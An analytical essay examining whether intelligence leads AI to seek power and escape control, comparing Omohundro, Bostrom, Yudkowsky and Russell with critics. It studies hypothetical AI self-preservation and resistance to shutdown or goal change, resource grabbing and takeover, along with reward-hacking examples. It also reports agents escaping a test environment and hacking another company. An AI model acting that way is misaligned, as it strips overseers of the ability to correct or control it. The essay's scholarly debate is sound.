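# Does intelligence lead to power-seeking and loss of control? The standard AI risk argument and its critics

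## The three ideas and the argument that joins them

The standard argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines much more capable than people would, by default, seek power and escape human control. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They worry that a machine with almost any goal would get further with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, and that a clever enough machine would therefore seek both. None of them expects machines to do this out of hatred for people.

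Critics reply that the argument links three different things. Intelligence is an ability, and power-seeking is a way of behaving. Control is a relation between a machine and the people around it, so it depends on the people too. A highly intelligent machine could seek nothing, and one that did seek power could fail to get any. The critics therefore ask for one reason to think that intelligence leads to power-seeking and another to think that power-seeking leads to loss of control. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone has supplied those reasons.

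### Intelligence, goals and agency

People in this debate use "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A taxi driver who finds the quickest way to any address has this skill, whatever her passenger plans to do there. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call it instrumental intelligence. They distinguish it from general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which they think includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. The driver uses general intelligence when she does her accounts or decides that she would rather be a nurse.

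Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program on an ordinary phone already beats the world champion. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in contract law, drug design and office politics as well. The definition leaves open whether it would be conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) suggest that "supercapability" might be the better word, since the argument needs only machines that are very good at the tasks needed to gain power.

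A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an instrumental goal as a stepping stone to something else. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for its own sake. People do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about.

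Goal-directed agency means choosing actions, across many situations, because one expects them to bring about some outcome. A traveller whose train doesn't come looks for a bus, and if there is no bus, she rings a friend with a car. She keeps changing her actions to reach the same destination. A station clock also does its job reliably, but it can't try another way to keep time when its battery runs out. There are many degrees of agency between the clock and the traveller, and where a given AI system falls is an open question.

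Words like "want" and "seek" describe behaviour here and don't imply feelings. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" for this reason. It suggests the kind of inner urge people struggle against, and people fill in tax forms without feeling such an urge.

### Power, control and misalignment

In this literature, power is whatever helps an agent achieve its goals, such as money, information, computing capacity, allies or legal authority. The same savings, for example, could pay for a holiday or an operation. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep such means. In this sense it is mostly innocent, and includes a couple saving for a deposit on a flat. Much confusion comes from conflating this with the far greater power that the standard argument requires, which is power over humanity as a whole, enough to bring about disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own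 future.

Control is the ability of humans to determine what a system does and to change it when they dislike the result. Correction means stopping, altering or retraining the system. A driving instructor, for example, has control through a second brake pedal, and pressing it is a form of correction. The pedal works even if the pupil is the better driver. According to the standard argument, however, the instructor would not keep this control if the pupil fully understood the pedal, had reasons to dislike it and could disable it.

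Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls, some of them will learn to hang up early. AI developers have the same problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a task repeatedly and a numerical reward adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the reward fails to capture the task. One program was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In the second, the reward is fine but the program learns a habit that suits only the training situations. Researchers trained a program to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields. It kept collecting them even in places without monsters,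 where they were useless.

Both programs were misaligned, but neither was dangerous. Misalignment comes in degrees, and it is much easier to show that some exists than to show that it will be large, lasting and directed at outcomes people could not tolerate.

### The argument in six steps

In these terms, the standard argument can be reconstructed as six steps, though none of its defenders lists them in quite this form.

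1. Capability: AI systems become much more capable than humans.
2. Agency: these systems act as agents with goals, over long stretches and in many situations.
3. Goals: their goals differ from human goals in ways that matter.
4. Power: power serves nearly any goal, so the systems seek it.
5. Correction: the systems resist when humans try to stop, alter or retrain them.
6. Control: the systems win, and humans do not regain control.

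Two theses support the middle steps of the argument. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. It supports the third step because it implies that high intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine was wise and kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. It supports the fourth and fifth steps. A machine that computes digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both can use more electricity, and both stop making progress when someone unplugs them.

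An early example illustrates most of the sequence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. If the robot can model the world and plan well, it will recognize that it can't play chess while switched off. By its own standard, being off is among the worst possible outcomes, so it acts to prevent that. Extra hardware would improve its play, so it tries to get some, regardless of who owns it. Omohundro warned that the robot would copy itself onto other machines and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

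The example also shows where the argument needs more support. Real chess programs do not behave this way. As Müller and Cannon point out, such a program optimises its play and has no information about anything beyond the board, so the capability in the first step has to be broad as well as great. Omohundro also assumed that the robot chooses all its actions by their effect on its future chess, which is the whole of the second step. Finally, whether the robot would succeed in stopping people from unplugging it depends on what those people do.

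Other writers divide the argument differently. Müller and Cannon reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control; and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The first premise combines a claim about capability with a claim about control, which makes the argument compact but obscures the gap between the two claims. Bales and colleagues organise the argument around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would build such systems. The six steps take the answer to the last question for granted, whereas Bales and colleagues mention competition between companies and between governments, people who dismiss the risk, and the possibility that a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once in use. They also advise reading the whole case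 as an attempt to show that its conclusion is plausible, not to prove it. That seems right, though some of the argument's defenders have claimed a good deal more.

### Two ways of merging the ideas

Critics object to what we will call the merger, which is treating intelligence, power-seeking and control as one package, so that evidence for the first counts as evidence for the other two. Someone relies on the merger if they read that a new AI model has beaten the experts at a mathematics test and conclude that a machine takeover has come closer. The conclusion may be true, but the test result bears directly on only the first of the six steps, and the reader has supplied the other five from elsewhere.

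The ideas can be merged conceptually or causally, and people often misunderstand each other's arguments because they have different kinds of merger in mind.

In the conceptual form, the definition of intelligence already includes the pursuit of goals. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to achieve it. Russell's definition, which Müller and Cannon quote, makes an entity intelligent to the extent that "what it does is likely to achieve what it wants". On definitions like these, anything intelligent is already an agent, so instrumental convergence applies without a separate step to establish agency. Bostrom's wording is a little more careful, because he defines intelligence as a skill, and a system can have a skill without using it.

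The causal form holds that the process developers use to make AI systems capable also tends to make them agentic and power-seeking, however one defines those words. Bales and colleagues take the main reason from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Systems that pursue goals competently are well placed to carry out complicated tasks in the real world, which customers will pay for. Developers may therefore build in goal pursuit on purpose. Auto-GPT, an early attempt, wrapped a chatbot in software that gave it internet access and let it work through tasks. Training for difficult tasks may also produce goal pursuit unintentionally, because pursuing a goal is a good way to do them. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes this, and argued in 2019 that developers can have advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense and would be better off with it.

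Each form faces different objections. Against the conceptual form, a critic can point out that a definition can't establish how actual AI systems behave. If "intelligent" means "pursues goals effectively", a model that passes every exam may still not be intelligent in that sense, and finding out requires evidence about the model. This objection is sound but more limited than critics sometimes suppose. It only rules out inferring from the definition that capable systems pursue goals. If training does turn those systems into agents, the danger is the same whatever we call them.

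Objections to the causal form have to be about facts: what training rewards, what habits it leaves behind, whether agency grows along with capability, and whether engineers can get one without the other. Experiments can count for or against the causal form, and careful wording can't replace them. Even if it is entirely correct, it gives us reason to expect only that machines would seek power, not that they would win, because winning also depends on their opponents and circumstances.

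### From Turing to autumn 2026

The argument is older than the field of AI. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 remark about keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing also wrote that year that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in an essay that most writers date to 1965, added the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at designing machines designs a better one still. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to Gizmodo, quotations of the passage nearly always drop that proviso, along with Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building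 the machine soon. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed tendencies, including self-protection, that he expected in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Häggström judges that Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* contained the whole argument, though it left part of it implicit. Bostrom stated the two theses formally in 2012 and built the book *Superintelligence* on them in 2014. A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes the book's conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) blamed AI's usual method of building an optimising machine and giving it an objective. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bluntest version so far, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

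For most of that history the two sides had little besides thought experiments to argue over. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident combined great technical skill, a search for resources and a failure of control, but it does not necessarily prove the whole argument. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superhuman systems able to acquire real power were coming soon. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI systems killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but that the risk from existing models was low. Both estimates can be right if AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable over the next few years. Critics of the standard argument doubt that greater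 danger follows from greater capability.

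## How Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell connect intelligence to power

Four writers supply most of the arguments that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and their arguments differ. Omohundro reached this conclusion first, by treating every intelligent system as something that pursues a goal. Bostrom separated intelligence from goals, then used a different argument to connect capability to power. Yudkowsky thinks that training a machine to succeed at difficult tasks makes it want things. Russell blames the practice of giving machines a fixed objective. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not apply to the others, so it matters which steps each writer argues for and which he assumes.

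### Omohundro's drives

In his 2008 paper, Omohundro set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal, then asked what such a system would do once it could alter its own software and hardware. He called the behaviors he predicted "drives."

The first drive is self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a faster way to search through positions will play better in every later game, so few other actions do as much for its goal. But changing itself is also dangerous, because a careless change might alter the goal, and the robot would then spend its whole future on something it now considers worthless. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, clarify their goals, and protect those goals from change. His example of the danger is an agent that loves books until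 an arsonist talks it into burning them. He allowed for a few exceptions, including one he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a system deliberately makes itself vengeful and lets everyone see it, because the threat of revenge deters attackers.

The drive to protect itself made the chess robot resist being unplugged, and the drive to acquire resources made it take hardware. Resources, in Omohundro's broad sense, include space, time, energy and matter, which help with nearly every goal.

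Omohundro supported this picture with a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. To maximise expected utility, an agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. According to the theorem, an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it did this sum. Omohundro illustrated inconsistency with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives round in circles. Rivals in a market or in nature punish only the inconsistencies they can currently exploit. Omohundro thought a machine that could rewrite itself would look for all of its inconsistencies in advance and end up close to the perfectly rational agent of the economics textbooks.

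Most of this argument depends on the definition. A faster search would also improve an ordinary chess program's play, but the program doesn't try to acquire one, so the benefit produces no drive. The utility theorem doesn't show that such a benefit would produce a drive in a given machine, because the theorem applies to agents that have preferences and can't show that the machine has any.

Omohundro accepted that designers could counteract the drives, and he kept that qualification in a later version on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013). But in the talk he doubted that the obvious methods would work. If engineers lock a system out of its own code, he argued, it will look for a way around the lock. If they make it averse to changing itself, it may build a second program to do the work. He thought it better to accept that such systems would improve themselves, and to build human values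 into them as well as intelligence.

### Bostrom's separation and the five convergent goals

Bostrom defined intelligence as a skill, separate from goals. He argued for the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He also disputed that a sufficiently clever machine would necessarily discover what is right and act on it. Even if some moral facts move anyone who fully grasps them, he argued, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still plan brilliantly.

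The thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Critics have since distinguished weaker and stronger versions of it.

If a machine could have almost any final goal, as Bostrom argued, nobody could predict from its intelligence alone that it would seek power. He suggested three other ways of predicting its behaviour. If the designers are competent, we can expect the machine to want what they intended. If it is a copy of a human brain, we can expect something like human motives. And if we know nothing about its final goal, we can still ask which intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal. He added that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help. This links intelligence to power-seeking even though final goals vary, because a more intelligent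 agent is more likely to notice that it could use more resources, such as electricity.

He named five of these convergent goals.

1. Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by being there. It need not value its own existence at all.
2. Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its final goals unchanged. An agent that wants paperclips can expect more of them if its future self wants them too. Bostrom thought this more basic than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself need not care which copy carries on.
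3. Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
4. Technological perfection. Better tools and more efficient algorithms turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
5. Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing capacity can go into almost any project, including backups and defences for whatever the agent already has.

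Bostrom attached limits to most of these instrumental goals. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it as a partner. One with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. More efficient looms were no improvement for the handloom weavers whose skills they made worthless, so whether a technology is better depends on whose goals it serves.

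The limits matter most for resources, since one might expect a machine with a modest goal to stop once it had enough. Bostrom answered with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again, and then more to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the gain never quite reaches zero. The machine would continue forever if it maximises expected utility, using the extra resources has no drawback for it, and it has nothing better to do. Even a small charge for electricity would be enough to make it stop. Bostrom states these conditions himself, and they exclude many machines.

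Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, a sphere of self-copying spacecraft spreading through the universe, rests on a larger assumption, that the agent has no serious rivals and can settle global policy alone. He called such an agent a singleton. For agents that may face others as powerful as themselves, he wrote that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". Because a singleton already has control, the 2012 paper explains what a machine would do with supremacy much better than how it would get it. In *Superintelligence* he tried to fill that gap by arguing that the first system of its kind might improve so quickly that it gained a decisive advantage over everybody else.

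Bostrom did much less to support the agency step. His 2012 paper refers to "artificial agents" in its subtitle, and its reasoning starts with an agent that already has a final goal. An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, criticizes him for treating having a goal as having a will. It points out that nobody who finds a printer producing blank page after blank page concludes that it is trying to consume all available resources. The criticism is half right. Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to have a will, if that means an inner urge. But it does require them to choose actions across many situations for the sake of an outcome, and the printer example shows that a machine can use up a lot of paper without doing so.

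### Yudkowsky on steering and wanting

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that prediction can be measured objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80 per cent likely. If we reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, but the error doesn't affect the point.) Claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8 on average, so the forecaster learns to exaggerate. If we instead reward it by the logarithm of the probability, an honest forecast scores best. Good predictors with the same information therefore end up agreeing, because they are all predicting the same world.

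Steering means choosing actions that bring about some outcome, and it can't be checked against reality the way a prediction can. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the same theorem as Omohundro, under which an efficient agent acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Evidence can correct the beliefs but not the utility function. "Accuracy converges; steering does not," they write. More data and computing power will tend to fix an AI system's false predictions, but won't by themselves bring its goals closer to the ones its makers intended.

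This definition makes the pursuit of outcomes part of intelligence, but the pursuit can be very narrow. One of their examples is the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board towards checkmate whatever a human opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off". A program can steer a chessboard better than any human without doing anything to prevent being turned off. For the standard argument, Yudkowsky needs machines that steer through the world at large, but a machine can meet this definition without doing that.

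He and Soares argue for that separately, mainly in the chapter "Learning to Want". *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, expands on the argument with examples of increasingly flexible mechanisms. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. Each time he moved the cricket a few inches away, she repeated the whole routine, forty times in all. In another colony, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably adapt better, looking for different twigs when the first ones snap. A driver with a mental map can find her way to new destinations, unlike one who has memorised "sharp left at the gas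 station".

At each stage, the animal or machine deals with a wider range of obstacles because it behaves more as if it wanted something. Natural selection repeatedly favoured this behaviour because it worked, and even a little of it was useful long before human brains existed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour it in AI for the same reason. They also reject the hope of building a superintelligence that only predicts, because predicting the physical world really well would require steering. The system would have to design experiments, notice halfway through that it needed stronger magnets, and decide what to think about next.

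This argument for agency is better than Omohundro's or Bostrom's because it concerns what training rewards, and observation could show it to be wrong. Its weak point is scope, since an agent can pursue one goal without seeking wider power, as the beaver builds a dam without trying to control the river. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the long-running computer science blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky can reply that Stockfish needs no inner desires to win. That is true, but the example only covers behavior within a chess game.

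### Training for one thing and getting another

Yudkowsky and Soares make the goals step of their argument in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", which, according to *Resources for Chapter 4*, addresses why an AI system trained to be helpful would want the wrong things. Their main argument is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to leave descendants, yet humans invented contraception. An alien who knew that our ancestors needed energy-rich food might predict that we would crave bear fat with honey and salt. Instead we buy ice cream, which appeals to the same tastes but which nobody could have predicted from the training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI system's internal numbers to improve its score, to produce similar surprises.

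They are careful not to base this on the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality* describes a mind that could get full marks in an ethics exam and still care only about making tiny titanium cubes. They write that such a mind is possible, but that this doesn't show how hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another. The *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, also concedes that paperclip-makers and kindly machines are both possible, and that the thesis doesn't tell us which of them people will build. The further claim that training favours strange and unintended preferences depends on the comparison with evolution.

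The rest of the argument is much like Bostrom's, but it usefully extends to machines with many goals. Bostrom's examples have a single goal, such as calculating pi. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider one machine that wants digits of pi, one that wants diamonds and one that wants its reward button to stay pushed, and note that all three would find factories useful. They then suppose that a realistic AI would have a jumble of odd goals. At least one of these would probably benefit from large-scale construction, which would be enough to give the AI a reason to build. On this argument, humans are at risk because they are in the way or because they are made of usable matter. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had made this point to the economist Bryan Caplan in a numbered list of statements that he challenged Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are "not automatically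 nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to be sure what he was agreeing to.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the others on correction. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* begins with a thought experiment about a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse it, even though you would enjoy the murders afterwards, because you now care about there being no murders. They argue that a machine has the same reason to refuse a change to its goals. They also make the stronger claim that a willingness to accept correction is "anti-natural" for a powerful general intelligence. Solving hard problems means finding strategies that nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles. They therefore expect that trying to combine such intelligence with a willingness to accept correction will probably spoil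 one or the other.

The stronger claim is doubtful. A good tax lawyer is skilled at finding ways around obstacles, yet she may never consider bribing the inspector. Her skill neither makes her honest nor makes honesty unnatural for her, and her honesty seems to depend on whether she wants to respect the law. If machines are similar, the difficulty is in giving them the right goals, which is hard enough, and intelligence is not a separate cause of that difficulty.

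The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional. It concerns what follows if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book's opening quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas. AI Frontiers (2025) summarises the conclusion as being that loss of control is the default outcome. Part of the reason is that developers would have to get it right without a proper rehearsal. Steven Adler's review of the book illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its engineers could only approximate Martian conditions beforehand. To explain how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares offer general reasons and then a fictional story that takes up the middle part of the book. Astral Codex Ten notes that they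 present the story as an example, not a forecast. Such a story can show how disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the whole book for relying on "unexamined premises". That is unfair to the steps on agency and goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares examine at length, but the criticism is stronger against the final step, that a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

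### Russell and the fixed objective

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people can't write down everything they care about, so a machine that is good enough at pursuing its objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he gives the example of social-media algorithms that were designed to get more clicks and, in his view, learned to do so by manipulating their users' preferences.

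The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that it might understand this perfectly well but have no reason to treat them as problems, because they would concern things people valued but had left out of its objective. He compares goals to the addresses a passenger gives a self-driving car. Improving the car's driving won't make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

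Russell's best-known example, in *Human Compatible*, is a robot whose owner tells it to fetch coffee. The robot works out that the coffee won't arrive if somebody turns it off on the way, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a fear of death. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" has become the slogan for this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example, and add that the robot might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would if that were the best way to deliver the coffee.

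Russell aimed this argument at people such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who held that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in. It works as an answer to LeCun, since the robot needs no instinct. But Russell also wrote that machines would acquire such subgoals from "any objective we do build in", which is too strong. A robot whose only objective is to make one cup of coffee in the next five minutes has a reason to stay on only for those five minutes. To act on that reason, it also has to know about its off switch, foresee that someone will use it, and have a way to prevent that without making the coffee late. Russell's point applies more to larger and longer tasks.

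In most of the article, Russell defends the capability step. One objection is that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but this has not protected them from us. He answers the claim that superintelligence is too distant to worry about by arguing that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

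Russell spends much less time on control. He writes that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off switch and "taken steps to prevent it", and that we can no more switch it off than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But Go players start with an empty board and the same rules, while people who build a machine decide where it runs, what it connects to and who can enter the building. Russell also complains that sceptics haven't explained why superintelligent systems will "necessarily" remain under human control. They haven't, and that is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that we would normally lose control.

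Russell worries about machines that do exactly what we told them to do, like the program that circled in the boat race to collect points. He wants to replace the standard model with machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction, an idea he and his colleagues worked out in the off-switch game. Yudkowsky is less hopeful because he thinks training doesn't reliably give a machine the objective we choose. The machine may learn to pursue something else, like the program that kept hoarding shields. If he is right, better objectives won't be enough.

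### Which of them merge the three ideas

| Step | Omohundro | Bostrom | Yudkowsky, with Soares | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Assumes it | Assumes it in 2012, argues for it in 2014 | Makes it the "if" of the book's title | Argues against those who rule it out |
| Agency | Puts it in the definition | Assumes it | Argues that training for success produces it | Assumes that engineers build it in |
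| Goals | Assumes a goal with no regard for people | Argues that any goal is possible | Argues that training produces unintended goals | Argues that people can't specify the right ones |
| Power | Argues from usefulness | Argues from usefulness, most strongly for an agent without rivals | Argues from usefulness | Argues from usefulness, briefly |
| Correction | Argues that the system resists | Argues that it protects itself and its goals | Argues that intelligence itself works against correction | Argues that a fixed objective gives it a reason to resist |
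| Control | Doubts that barriers would hold | Assumes it in 2012, argues for it in 2014 | Argues for it, partly through a story | Argues by analogy with Go |

"Merger" fairly describes how Omohundro treats intelligence and agency. He defines every intelligent system as an agent with a goal, and the drives follow from that definition. He also argues that self-improvement would make such systems more rational, but this argument concerns systems that are already agents.

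Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so this description fits his treatment of them poorly. It fits his 2012 treatment of power better, because there the most alarming kind of power-seeking comes from an agent with no opponents left.

Yudkowsky's definition of steering combines intelligence and agency, but he also argues that the two are connected, so criticizing the definition doesn't refute him. Of the three, only Yudkowsky says outright that intelligence and resistance to correction tend to occur together. Critics are right that he merges these two, but he intends this as a conclusion, so they still have to show what is wrong with his reasons.

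Russell's definition of intelligence mentions what an entity wants, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that intelligence becomes dangerous when people combine it with a fixed objective, which they could stop doing. He comes closest to treating intelligence and power as the same thing when he discusses control, where he moves from a machine clever enough to foresee that people might use the off switch to one that has already prevented them from using it.

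## Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout the argument

Bostrom calls a machine intelligent if it plans well, and superintelligent if it far outperforms people in nearly every domain. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument needs both ideas but can't combine them. They accuse its defenders of equivocation, which means using one word in two senses and so making a bad argument look good. For example, banks are a safe place for money and every river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that a river is a safe place for money, because "bank" has changed its meaning.

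### Two premises, two senses

Müller and Cannon's version of the argument has two premises, that superintelligent AI would be out of human control and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept each premise, but on different readings of "intelligence". The first is plausible if the word means general intelligence, because it is hard to control something that outwits you at everything. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, since skill at finding means can serve any end. But the conclusion doesn't follow from premises that use "intelligence" in different senses.

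An obvious answer is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a generally intelligent machine would have both. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and the rest might lead it to give up making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon therefore try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout, starting with general intelligence. They argue that a system with this kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. People often do this, especially when two goals conflict. A woman who wants both a promotion and evenings with her children has to decide which matters more, and she may end up wanting the promotion less. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask what the point was, and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do at least as much. Müller and Cannon object that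 the orthogonality thesis, if it covers general intelligence, "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", though they don't claim that cleverer beings are automatically better.

That overstates Bostrom's thesis, which is that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. This could be true even of a machine that was excellent at reflection, as long as reflection could lead it to any goal. To defeat the argument, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection tends to lead away from dangerous goals. Human history doesn't clearly support this, since people have reasoned their way into fanaticism as well as out of it.

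Müller and Cannon then read "intelligence" as instrumental throughout the argument. They grant that a superintelligent planner that never questions its goal is possible, but they doubt that it would escape human control. AlphaGo is already superhuman at Go and threatens nobody. Their test case, which Häggström quotes, is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. On the standard argument, this machine might work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win while switched off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of all this would never realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it is better to keep a promise. They call the line between the two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

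They still expect that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage, but they deny that superintelligence would be the reason.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip-making machine needs to be good at achieving its goal, which is what instrumental intelligence means. He adds that he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

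He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would be worse than humans at something important. He is unsure how often it would do so, but he mainly argues that reflection would rarely change the goal, for the reason behind Bostrom's goal-content integrity. If the paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce.

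Häggström allows for exceptions in which a machine changes its final goal. In his example, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its own goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

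His answer about the Go machine depends on two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But greater intelligence makes false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less strongly accessible, because the machine is less likely to conclude that they are true. To a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, it wouldn't be bad in that sense, and the machine would be right not to conclude that it was.

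Häggström considers the objection that this answer works only because he has defined "bad" to suit the machine. The word might instead have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. He tries two such meanings, in which an act is bad if it breaks more of the Ten Commandments or if it lowers the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. He leaves some questions unsettled about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants, but concludes that the argument for existential risk is still well worth taking seriously.

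### Understanding ethics without caring about it

With either of those meanings, the Go machine could easily conclude that killing everyone is bad, but that conclusion would be about commandments or pleasure, which have nothing to do with winning at Go. People often understand a rule without feeling bound by it. An atheist may know which foods a religion forbids and eat them anyway, and a con artist may understand trust better than his victims do.

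Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some pull against doing it. If they are right, the trickster has only predicted what other people would call wrong, without making a moral judgement. But a machine that only predicted such judgements could still bargain, plan and deceive. So it seems possible for a system to reason about ethics without being moved by it.

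Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" combines being good at many things with being able to judge whether a goal is worth having. AlphaGo is harmless because it lacks the first ability. A machine that could outwit people in contract law, drug design and office politics might be hard to control even if it never considered whether its goal was worth having. If "intelligence" means only the first ability, broad instrumental intelligence, in both premises, the argument doesn't equivocate. But its defenders then have to show that such a machine would be out of human control, because the definition doesn't establish that.

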